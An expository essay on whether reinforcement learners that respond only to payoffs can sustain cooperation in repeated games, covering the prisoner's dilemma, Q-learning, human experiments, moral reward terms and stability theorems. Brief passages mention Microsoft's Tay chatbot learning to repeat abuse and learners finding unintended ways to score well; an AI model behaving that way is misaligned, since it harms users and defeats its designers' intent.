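# Whether agents that learn only from feedback, without fixed norms, can sustain stable cooperation

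## Background: repeated games and the problem of cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, which makes it the standard model of a lasting relationship between neighbours, firms or states. An old question about such relationships is whether order can arise among agents that respond only to consequences. A *feedback-only learner* changes its behaviour only in response to the payoffs it receives, and payoffs can overturn any rule it holds. It has no idea of fairness and does not keep promises on principle. It becomes more likely to repeat an action after a good result and less likely after a bad one.

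Philosophers disagreed about a version of this question long before game theory existed. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and concluded that people need a common power strong enough to punish them. He also considered the counterexample of bees and ants, which live together peaceably guided only by their "particular judgements and appetites". He replied that each of these insects serves the group by following its own inclination because its private good is also the common good, whereas people compete with one another and their private good differs from the common good.

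The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) quotes David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Hume nevertheless thought that people could establish rules of property without a state. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, explains why through his example of two men rowing a boat. Each has an interest in rowing if the other rows too, so no one needs to force them. In his account, a convention gains strength slowly as people repeatedly experience the harm of breaking it, which comes close to describing learning from feedback. The two examples differ in structure, though, because a rower wants to row when his partner does, whereas a farmer who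 has already received help would rather not return it.

David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, defended morality as a rational constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest, because people who each maximise directly often all end up worse off than they could have been. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return, and otherwise defects. This works only if agents can read one another's dispositions fairly well. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objected that the argument may apply only to a single reasoner who enters a population of simple rule-followers. Even if that objection fails, an agent that learns only from feedback cannot be a constrained maximiser, because it would have to keep its disposition even when dropping it would bring more reward. If such an agent comes to cooperate, it must do so in something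 like the way Hume described.

### A single round

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual test case because it puts individual interest in sharp conflict with the common good. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R (the reward), and if both defect, each receives P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S and are commonly set to 5, 3, 1 and 0.

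If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, a player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a player more whatever the other does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

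The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a benefit b, where b > c > 0. *The Social Life of Automata* (Sigmund, 1998) gives the payoffs as T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, these are 3, 2, 0 and −1, the numbers *Norms and Games* (Spiekermann, 2008) uses to introduce the dilemma. A player then earns exactly 1 more by refusing to help than by helping, whatever the other player does.

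Small changes in the order of the payoffs produce different problems. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who hunts stag, or by hunting stag alone, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The difficulty is trusting the partner to come. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a stag brings each hunter 4, a hare brings 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the hunter believes the partner is more than 75% likely to come.

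In *chicken*, also called the hawk–dove game, two players contest a prize and each may fight or yield. *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* includes a case with a prize of 3 and a fighting cost of 4. With these values, in the standard version of the game, two fighters average (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 each, two yielders share the prize at 1.5 each, and a fighter who meets a yielder takes all 3. The best reply to a player who is certain to fight is to yield and take 0, so a believable threat to fight can make the other player yield.

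| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibria in which neither player randomises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both defect |
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken (prize 3, cost 4) | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | One fights and the other yields |

### What repetition changes

When players expect to meet again, defecting now can lower their payoffs in later rounds. How much this matters depends on the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to the present one. A payoff two rounds away has weight γ², and so on. We can also read γ as the probability that there will be another round, in which case a value of 0.9 means ten rounds on average.

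Take a player whose partner will cooperate until someone defects and will then defect for ever. Steady cooperation brings the player 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. Defection brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the totals are 30 and 14, so cooperation is much the better choice. With γ = 0.3 they are about 4.3 and 5.4, and defection wins. The general condition for cooperation is

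γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 1/2 for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 1/3 for the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. In any donation game the threshold is simply c/b.

All this assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know that the game has exactly 100 rounds, then round 100 is a single-round dilemma and they defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not behave this way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians at the RAND Corporation who devised the dilemma, had two colleagues play it 100 times in 1950 to find out whether players would learn to reach the equilibrium of constant defection. The two did not settle into it. John Nash, who commented on the results, pointed out that human players cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. An agent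 that learns only from feedback does not reason backwards at all, so the argument does not directly apply to it.

### Five fixed strategies

Much of the research on learning in repeated games either pairs learners with *rule-followers*, agents whose rule stays fixed whatever they earn, or compares learners' behavior with such rules. The table gives the move that each of five rules common in this research prescribes, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

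| Strategy | First move | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | C | C | D | D | C |

None of the five strategies is best against every opponent. As Sigmund notes, a sufficiently patient player does best by always defecting against an opponent who always cooperates, and by always cooperating against one who plays grim trigger. Tit-for-tat became famous when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, but its success depends on which strategies it faces. In a later tournament that closely copied Axelrod's set-up, it finished fourteenth of fifty.

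The rules also differ in what follows a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Two grim players never return to mutual cooperation. Two players who follow win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating.

This quick recovery makes the punishment mild. A player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gets T and then P before cooperation resumes, instead of R and R. Continuing to cooperate is at least as good only if γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives the strict form of this condition. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. With the most familiar prisoner's dilemma payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1, which no discount factor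 below 1 can reach. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore an equilibrium among patient players in the first game but never in the second, so results about it in one may not hold in the other.

Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium with itself if γ is at least 1/3 in the donation game, or at least 2/3 in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A stricter test, *subgame perfection*, requires that the strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. Grim trigger and always defect pass this test, but tit-for-tat fails because it retaliates after a stray defection, when the injured player would usually do better to forgive.

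### The folk theorem

Always defect is thus still an equilibrium of the repeated game, alongside several cooperative ones. The general result, the *folk theorem*, covers any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other does (in the prisoner's dilemma, more than P). If the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, mutual cooperation can therefore make up any fraction of the rounds in equilibrium, from none to all.

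Many of these equilibria give the players unequal payoffs. Suppose that one player cooperates in every round while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, and that both defect permanently after any departure from this pattern. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first player averages 1.5 and the second averages 4. At γ = 0.9 neither gains by departing from the pattern, because even the exploited player prefers 1.5 to 1. Some strategies are designed to produce unequal outcomes like this, the best known being extortion. Several types of equilibrium exist even if each player can condition its move only on the previous round. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four symmetric types for such players in the donation game: both cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or they use "equalizers", strategies that fix the other player's payoff regardless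 of what the other does.

The effect of repetition is easiest to see when players have only two options, grim trigger and always defect. With γ = 0.9, two grim players earn 30 each over the whole game and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector meets a grim player, the defector earns 14 and the grim player 9. The payoffs are now ordered R > T > P > S, which *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* gives as the mark of a stag hunt. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma of Hume's farmers into the stag hunt of his rowers. Grim trigger has the higher expected payoff if a player puts the chance that the other will play it above 1/17. But a player who has met only defectors has no reason to put it even that high, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The folk theorem doesn't explain how players reach one equilibrium rather than another, which is most of the question for agents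 that learn.

### How a learner updates

Q-learning is the rule that researchers most often use to study it. The learner keeps a table with one number, a *Q-value*, for every action in every situation. The number is a running estimate of the long-run payoff from taking that action there and choosing well afterwards. If the learner remembers one round, there are four situations (both cooperated, both defected, or one of the two defected alone) and two actions, so the table has eight entries. Usually the learner takes the action with the higher entry. With a small probability ε, the *exploration rate*, it tries an action at random. After each round it corrects the entry it has just used:

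new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate in the new situation − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Take α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose both players cooperated last round. The learner's estimates in this situation are 20 for defecting and 19.7 for cooperating, so it defects. The other player cooperates, and the learner collects 5, the highest payoff in the game. The learner is now in the situation where it alone defected, and its best estimate there, learned from earlier rounds, is only 12. The sum in the brackets is 5 + 0.9 × 12 − 20 = −4.2, so the estimate for defecting falls from 20 to 19.58. This is below the 19.7 for cooperating, so the next time both players have cooperated, the learner will cooperate unless it happens to explore.

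This calculation does not include promises, fairness or the other player's motives. The learner has moved towards cooperation because of what tends to follow defection. With a partner that never retaliates, it could as easily move towards defection, because the value of the new situation would be high and the estimate for defecting would rise. If the partner is also learning, the consequences of each action keep changing while the learner tries to estimate them.

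Bertrand and colleagues study two Q-learners that share one table and remember one round. They identify three symmetric policies that are consistent with their own Q-values, and tit-for-tat is not among them: always defect, grim trigger and, if γ is high enough and exploration low enough, win-stay, lose-shift. Agents with the same payoffs and update rule can therefore end in lasting defection or in cooperation, depending partly on their initial Q-values.

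Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove a more general result about this kind of selection, though for more sophisticated agents. Their players form beliefs about one another's strategies, test those beliefs against what they observe and calculate approximate best replies. Players occasionally discard a belief that has passed its test, and they do so more often when their payoffs are lower, so the worst-off player is the most likely to upset an arrangement. If all players follow the same rule for this exploration, play in the long run is nearly always at approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. If one player's rule keeps it exploring at payoffs where the others would mostly stop, selection can shift towards equilibria that give that player a higher payoff.

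## What it means to decide from feedback alone

The Q-learner described above is one example of a feedback-only learner, but the definition has to distinguish such learners from other agents that learn. A feedback-only learner tries to increase only its own payoff from the game. Any payoff it receives can change what it does next, whatever the other players did to produce it. A learner that has cooperated for ten thousand rounds still fits the definition if it would stop once cooperation no longer increased its payoff.

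Such learners differ in what they observe. Some see only their own payoff. Others also see the other players' moves, including the Q-learner with one round of memory, which can learn that its partner tends to defect after it does. A still better-informed learner also sees *sanctions*, the costs or benefits that one agent imposes on another because of what the other did. A learner that sees only its own payoff can detect the loss from a fine but cannot tell it from a bad harvest, and it learns nothing from the fines that others pay. A learner that sees sanctions can treat another agent's fine as a clue to what the same act would cost it.

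Experimenters can control what feedback people see. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* used a game in which group members decide how much money to put into a common pot, and in which contributions tend to fall over the rounds. After each round, some participants saw only their own earnings, and others saw only what their groupmates had contributed. If contributions fall purely because people learn that contributing loses them money, contributions should fall only when people can see their earnings. The study found this kind of learning more important than a fair-minded willingness to match what others give. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes a method that also hides the fact that other people are involved. Players believe they are putting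 virtual coins into a box with uncertain returns, but they are actually playing one another.

### Planners, imitators and rule-followers

Suppose several pairs of agents have been cooperating in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and someone announces that the cost of helping will rise to 4 from the next round. Two cooperators will then each lose 1 per round, and both would do better if neither helped.

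A rational planner who knows the game works this out and stops helping at once. A feedback-only learner keeps helping, because it learns only from payoffs and the announcement isn't one. It stops only after enough losses have lowered its estimated payoff for cooperating below its estimate for defecting. An imitator, which copies whoever is doing best, keeps helping until it sees someone who refuses to help and earns more. It may then switch without having tried defection itself. Two rule-followers who play tit-for-tat never stop, and each loses 1 every round.

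An agent whose reward contains a moral term is harder to classify, because it also learns from experience. If its reward is the two players' combined payoff, it will eventually stop helping, since each act of help now subtracts 4 from that total and adds only 3. If its reward is simply a bonus for each act of help, it will keep helping.

Before the announcement, all of these agents might have made the same moves, so nobody could have told them apart by their cooperation alone.

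### The minimal social situation

The purest case of learning from one's own payoff comes from psychology experiments of the 1950s, which Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2010) describe in *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations*. Sidowski seated two people in separate rooms, attached electrodes to their hands and gave each of them two buttons. One button gave points to the person in the other room, and the second gave that person a painful shock. Neither knew that the other existed. Later researchers used points alone and typically found that about 75% of choices were helpful after 200 rounds.

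Colman and colleagues give a more everyday example. Alf packs either raisins or cheese sticks for his son each day, and Beth packs either popcorn or peanuts for her daughter. The children share their snacks at school without telling their parents. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter to cheese, so each parent's choice determines whether the other's child falls ill.

In this game, a player's payoff depends entirely on the other player's choice. It is the donation game with the cost c set to zero. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by defecting, so the only difficulty is finding the helpful choice without knowing that it helps anyone.

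The usual explanation is that people repeat a choice that paid and change one that hurt. This is win-stay, lose-shift, and it produces the same moves as the strategy of that name in the earlier table, although here a player needs to see only its own payoff. (With less clear-cut payoffs, a learner needs an aspiration level to separate good results from bad.) Play from each possible start runs as follows:

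- Both cooperate → both cooperate, and so on for ever.
- Both defect → both cooperate.
- One cooperates and one defects → both defect → both cooperate.

In the last case, the cooperator gets hurt and switches to defecting, while the defector is rewarded and keeps defecting. Both now defect, so both get hurt and switch to cooperating. The pair therefore cooperates from the third round at the latest, sometimes after a round of mutual defection.

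Larger groups behave differently. Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved in 1990 that when players sit in a circle and each rewards or hurts the next, win-stay, lose-shift always leads to full cooperation if the number of players is 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. Let 0 stand for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A player keeps its choice if the neighbour who controls its payoff cooperated, and flips it if that neighbour defected. So its next number is its own plus that neighbour's, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. After two steps, the neighbour's number has been added twice and cancels out, which leaves the player's original number plus that of the player two seats away. After four steps, the sum is the player's original number plus that of the player four seats away. In a circle of four, that is the same player, so the two numbers cancel and everyone cooperates.

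In odd-sized groups, the same arithmetic prevents cooperation unless everyone happens to start with the same choice. Everyone cooperates in a given round only if everyone made the same choice in the round before. But after the first round the number of defectors is always even, because each player's previous number is counted twice in the total, so an odd group can never all defect. The probability that everyone starts alike is 1/4 for three players and 1/16 for five. Six players succeed from only 4 of their 64 possible starts.

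Colman and colleagues tested these predictions on 85 students, in ten pairs and in five groups each of three, four and six. Each student pressed one of two keys 200 times and received 5 pence or nothing after each press. Random delays kept the timing from revealing that the students were linked, and in a questionnaire afterwards nobody had guessed that other people were involved. In pairs, the share of cooperative choices rose from 57% in the first fifty rounds to 67% in the last fifty. Groups of three and four stayed at about 50%, which is chance, and groups of six showed no upward trend. The rise in pairs is modest and comes from twenty people. It was not quite significant in an analysis of variance (p = 0.09), but a time-series analysis, which suits such data better, found a clear increase.

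Three further experiments tried to make the task easier:

- **Information.** The experimenters told 45 students that their computers were linked. Pairs did slightly worse than those who knew nothing, and larger groups did not improve.
- **Discussion.** Another 45 students played 50 rounds for 50 pence a time and could talk after every ten. Pairs reached 80%. Two of the five groups of three cooperated fully in the last ten rounds, after they had learned that they affected one another's payoffs. They seem to have worked out the puzzle, which is something other than learning from feedback. Groups of four stayed near chance.
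- **Higher stakes.** In groups of three and four, 35 students gained £1 after a good result and lost 50 pence after a bad one. They showed no clear improvement over 50 rounds.

According to the theorem, groups of four should have done well, and error probably explains why they didn't. Simulations came close to the data when players failed to repeat a rewarded choice 20% of the time and failed to change an unrewarded one 50% of the time, with both rates slowly falling. So people mostly repeated rewarded choices but were about as likely to repeat an unrewarded choice as to change it. At these rates, a pair in which one player has just defected has about a 10% chance of making the two correct steps back to mutual cooperation. A group of four needs four correct steps from every member, and its chance is about 0.04%.

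Colman had proved earlier that, in a group of any size, the probability of cooperation approaches 1 in the long run if players sometimes cooperate when the rule calls for defection but never do the reverse. But people who do not know which button helps others cannot limit their errors to that kind. Pairs of such people, learning from payoffs alone, did come to help each other, but slowly and in a game where helping required no sacrifice.

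### Whether a reward is already a premise

Arguably, no agent starts without premises. Someone decides what counts as a reward, how many rounds the agent remembers, how heavily it discounts the future, how often it explores and what its initial estimates are. Those estimates can determine whether two Q-learners end up cooperating, and a discount factor as low as 0.3 can make defection more rewarding than cooperation even against grim trigger. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) adds that selfishness can count as a moral choice, a form of rational egoism.

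These settings are not norms about how to treat others. A feedback-only learner would have no reason to change its estimates if a machine that made the same moves replaced its partner, because its calculation does not depend on whether anyone receives the other payoff. The learner differs from an egoist, who believes that other people's interests give one no reason to act, because it has no beliefs about those interests.

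This answers the objection only in part. A designer who sets the discount factor to 0.3 has largely decided that the agents will defect, and may be responsible for the result, even without giving them a norm about defection. "Without fixed norms" therefore means that the agent has no built-in standard for how others should fare or what it owes them, not that it is free of a designer's influence.

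### Rewards that refer to others

An agent whose reward includes a penalty for other players' losses still has to learn what its actions lead to, but its reason to help is built into the reward. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, refusing to help saves the agent 1 and deprives its partner of 3. If the agent loses λ for each unit its partner loses as a result, refusing carries a penalty of 3λ, so helping is better whenever λ is above 1/3. In general the threshold is c/b, which is also the minimum discount factor at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation. But a high discount factor supports cooperation only when the partner will retaliate, while the penalty works even in a single round or with a partner who never retaliates.

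Tennant and colleagues built several learners of this kind. All used ordinary Q-learning with one round of memory, a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 and initial estimates of zero, and each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. The learners differed only in their rewards, which the table shows for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Learner and its reward | Both cooperate | Only the learner cooperates | Only the learner defects | Both defect |
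|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: its own payoff | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian: the sum of both payoffs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality: 1 minus the gap divided by the sum | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness: 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A "deontological" learner, meanwhile, lost 5 whenever it defected against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round.

The utilitarian learner's reward is 1 higher when it cooperates, whatever its partner does, and the kind learner's is 5 higher, so a partner's defection gives neither of them a reason to change. Consistent with this, utilitarian, kind and deontological learners always cooperated with one another, and the selfish learner exploited them in every run. The equality learner does best by matching its partner's move. It ended in mutual defection with the selfish learner in every run and with another equality learner in half the runs,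 although in longer runs it slowly came to cooperate.

The built-in term need not be benevolent. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) also tested learners with the opposite aims, including one that tried to minimise the combined payoff and one that earned 5 for defecting against a partner who had previously cooperated. They formed populations of 16, with eight agents of one type and one of each other type. All agents used the same learning method. Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, where the majority was utilitarian or kind, and lowest where the majority tried to minimise the combined payoff. Selfish learners, which come closest to the definition used here, mostly defected in most populations.

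Fairness terms change the game in a different way. *Inequity aversion* subtracts from an agent's payoff α times the amount by which the other player is ahead and β times the amount by which the agent is ahead. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator then brings 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation once β exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector brings −5α, which is still worse than the 1 from mutual defection. The single-round dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt.

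To apply such a term, an agent has to know how others are doing, and simulations usually give it the others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) withheld them. Its agents learned to predict their own rewards, then applied the same model to other agents to estimate what they themselves would have earned in the other's place. They were tested in three group games, including one in which agents must clean a river, for no direct reward, so that apples keep growing for everyone. In all three, the best of these agents earned more in total than learners without a social term. A feedback-only learner could make the same estimates of other agents' rewards, but it would use them only to help predict its own payoffs.

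An update rule can also contain a premise about others. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) describes a learner whose reward is only its own payoff, but which updates its estimates only after rounds in which all players acted alike. It therefore never learns from the 5 it could get by exploiting a cooperator, or from the 0 it gets by cooperating with a defector. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, its estimates settle at 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 for cooperating and 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 for defecting, so it cooperates, whereas ordinary Q-learners in the same experiment learned always to defect. If the Kant-Q learner's partner then switched permanently to defection, its estimates would not change, and it would keep cooperating for 0 when defecting would earn it 1. Because no run of bad payoffs can stop it cooperating, it is not a feedback-only learner, even though its reward is only its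 own payoff.

### Whether good conduct should depend on luck

Some writers on machine ethics think learners should have fixed moral premises. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a system that learns its values entirely from others has good ones only through "epistemic luck", meaning that its data happened to be good. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and was repeating abuse within a day. Olson proposes giving the system basic principles, such as the wrongness of harming people, and letting it accept a learned moral norm only if it can justify the norm from those principles.

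Olson also proposes a test in which a system is trained on examples with correct moral judgements, and then on the same examples with the judgements reversed. Its views on conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, should change, but it should still hold that one should not hit people. Olson has in mind systems that learn from what people say, but the argument also applies to systems that learn from payoffs. An agent that learns only from feedback would fail the test by design, because if the payoffs for helping and harming were swapped, its conduct would eventually change to match.

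*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) sets out the case for learning from the bottom up. Rules written in advance cannot cover every situation, and nobody has managed to define "harm" for a robot in general terms. Rules can also conflict, as in an Isaac Asimov story where a robot endangers its human colleagues by standing still because every move threatens to break one of its laws. A learner can adapt when a society's standards change and pick up preferences that people find hard to state. The paper also cites the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that moral reasoning is harder to remove from a system if it develops alongside the system's other abilities than if it is added at the end.

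However, they favour a hybrid over pure bottom-up learning. In this hybrid, people choose the moral principle, for instance as a reward, and the agent learns how to act on it. They accept that learners can find unintended ways to score well, that an adversary can corrupt what learners learn from, and that selfish learners often end up defecting in social dilemmas. They leave open who should choose the principle.

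Olson acknowledges a related difficulty, which is that encoded principles also come from someone, so the system merely gives its designers a higher standing than the people it meets later. Olson proposes making the principles extremely abstract so that they depend less on one society's outlook. That may make an agent's behaviour depend less on luck, but it does not determine how well the agent will do. "Maximise the combined payoff" is about as abstract as a principle can be, and the learner that followed it did worse than its selfish partner in every run.

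## What "stable" means, and what learning from feedback can guarantee

Researchers who report stable cooperation among learners can mean different things by "stable", and the same pattern of play can be stable in one sense but not another.

### Resting points, equilibria and recovery

A *resting point* of a learning rule is a state that the rule leaves unchanged on average. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Q-learners that play the donation game with no memory of earlier rounds, so that defection always yields a higher payoff. Learners with optimistic enough initial estimates settle into cooperating most of the time if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.42 for b = 3 and c = 1.

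This happens because learners correct their estimates only for the actions they take. While both rate cooperation higher, they rarely try defection, so their estimates for it climb slowly. Once those estimates overtake the ones for cooperation, both defect. They then correct their estimates for defection in almost every round, and those estimates soon fall because mutual defection gives poor results. A player who always defected would earn more, so this resting point is not an equilibrium.

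At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but learners may not return to it after a disturbance. A state is *asymptotically stable* if learners that start close enough to it move back to it. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies two Q-learners that have no memory and choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. As the discount factor increases, the only resting point becomes unstable and the learners circle around it without settling.

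With other settings, the same learners' cooperation is *metastable*, meaning that it lasts long enough to look settled but eventually breaks down.

A strategy that nearly everyone in a population uses is *evolutionarily stable* if every rare alternative earns less against it than it earns against itself. If an alternative earns the same, the common strategy must earn more against that alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

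The last sense of "stable" assumes that agents never stop making occasional errors, whether by mistake or by experimenting. They therefore eventually leave every state, however well it resists small disturbances. A state is *stochastically stable* if the share of time agents spend in it does not shrink to zero as the error rate approaches zero.

### A stag hunt with two verdicts

*Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) uses a version of the stag hunt in which two players earn 50 each if both hunt stag and 40 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 30 and the stag hunter earns 10. Hunting stag therefore earns more on average only if the other player is more than 60% likely to hunt stag too.

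Both conventions are evolutionarily stable. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters earns 30 while the others earn about 50, and a lone stag hunter among hare hunters earns 10 while the others earn about 40.

Now suppose there are eleven hunters. Each season, every hunter makes the best reply to the whole group's choices in the previous season, except that with probability 1% it picks the other animal by mistake. If everyone hunts stag and four hunters make a mistake in the same season, the group goes back to hunting stag, because seven of the eleven still hunted stag and 7/11 is above 60%. Five simultaneous mistakes switch the whole group to hunting hare, and switching it back takes seven. Five happen about once in 23 million seasons and seven about once in 300 billion, so over the very long run the group spends more than 99.99% of its time hunting hare.

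Hunting stag is therefore evolutionarily stable but not stochastically stable. It is still durable in practice, since a group that starts out hunting stag can expect to continue for 23 million seasons. Whether that counts as stable depends on how long the agents play.

Hunting hare wins here because it is *risk-dominant*, meaning that it has the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to do either (35 against 30). Geng and colleagues find a similar pattern in Q-learners that play the stag hunt. If exploration is rare, they spend more time cooperating when R + S is greater than T + P. In this game the sums are 60 and 70, which favours hare. But which outcome is stochastically stable depends on the learning rule, and Pradelski and Young designed one that makes hunting stag the stochastically stable outcome of the same game.

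### Learners who do not know one another's payoffs

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if the way a player changes its strategy does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. The change may depend on their strategies and on the player's own payoffs. Every feedback-only learner is uncoupled, and a learner that sees only its own payoffs is *completely uncoupled*.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no rule in a broad class of uncoupled rules converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. In one of its examples, three players in a circle each choose heads or tails, and each receives 1 if their choice differs from the next player's. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 50%.

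Suppose player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, receives 1.1 instead of 1 for choosing heads when player 1 chooses tails. In equilibrium, player 1 must choose heads with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52%, because otherwise player 3 would prefer one side. So player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on a payoff that player 1 does not know.

Suppose player 1 is at 52% and the other two are at 50%. This is the equilibrium of the changed game, so a convergent rule must leave player 1 there. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at 52% in the original game, where it should move back to 50%. The same argument applies to any small displacement of any of the three players, so none of them directly corrects its own displacement. The matrix that describes how small disturbances develop therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, which means its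 eigenvalues sum to zero. The real parts of the eigenvalues are the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink. They would all have to be negative for play to return to equilibrium, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

The theorem assumes that strategies change smoothly and without randomness, and that the change depends only on current strategies, not on the history of play. It does not assume that players are rational, or even that they try to improve their payoffs. The theorem would not apply to a rule that moved everyone straight to the equilibrium, but such a rule would have to use all the players' payoffs. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) adds that computing even one step of such a rule is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

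Uncoupled rules do converge in some families of games, including those that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out dominated actions. The single-round prisoner's dilemma is one of these games, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning its equilibrium, but that equilibrium is mutual defection.

Randomness and a little memory are enough to solve part of the problem. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that if a game has a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, players who remember two rounds can reach it. A player repeats its action if no one changed their choice between the last two rounds and its own choice was a best reply. Otherwise it picks at random. This rule still requires players to see one another's moves.

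### Trial and error

*Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) removed that requirement. Its agents see only their own payoffs, and each has one of four moods. A content agent repeats its usual action but, with a small probability ε, tries another and adopts it if the payoff is higher. If its payoff changes while it repeats its usual action, another agent must have changed its behaviour. The agent becomes watchful if its payoff fell and hopeful if it rose. If the fall lasts another round, the agent becomes discontent and chooses at random until it happens to settle on an action.

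Young proved that such agents play a pure equilibrium in nearly all rounds if ε is small enough. The proof requires that the game has a pure equilibrium and that any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside the group. Outside equilibrium, some agent can improve its payoff with a single successful experiment, which takes on the order of 1/ε rounds. Leaving an equilibrium for good requires at least two experiments close together, which takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. With ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 rounds against 10,000. The agents never converge, but they spend far longer in equilibrium than out of it. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, they therefore spend most of their time in mutual defection.

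Pradelski and Young changed the rule so that discontent agents settle more readily on actions with higher payoffs. In the stag hunt, such agents favour stag only very slightly. With the settling probabilities from Pradelski and Young's example and ε = 0.01, two discontent hunters who try each animal equally often are only about 10% more likely to settle directly on stag than on hare. For them to spend ten times as long hunting stag as hunting hare, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁵⁰, and they would then stay with either animal for something like 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. The theorem is correct, but with these numbers we can't use it to predict what two hunters would do in any realistic period.

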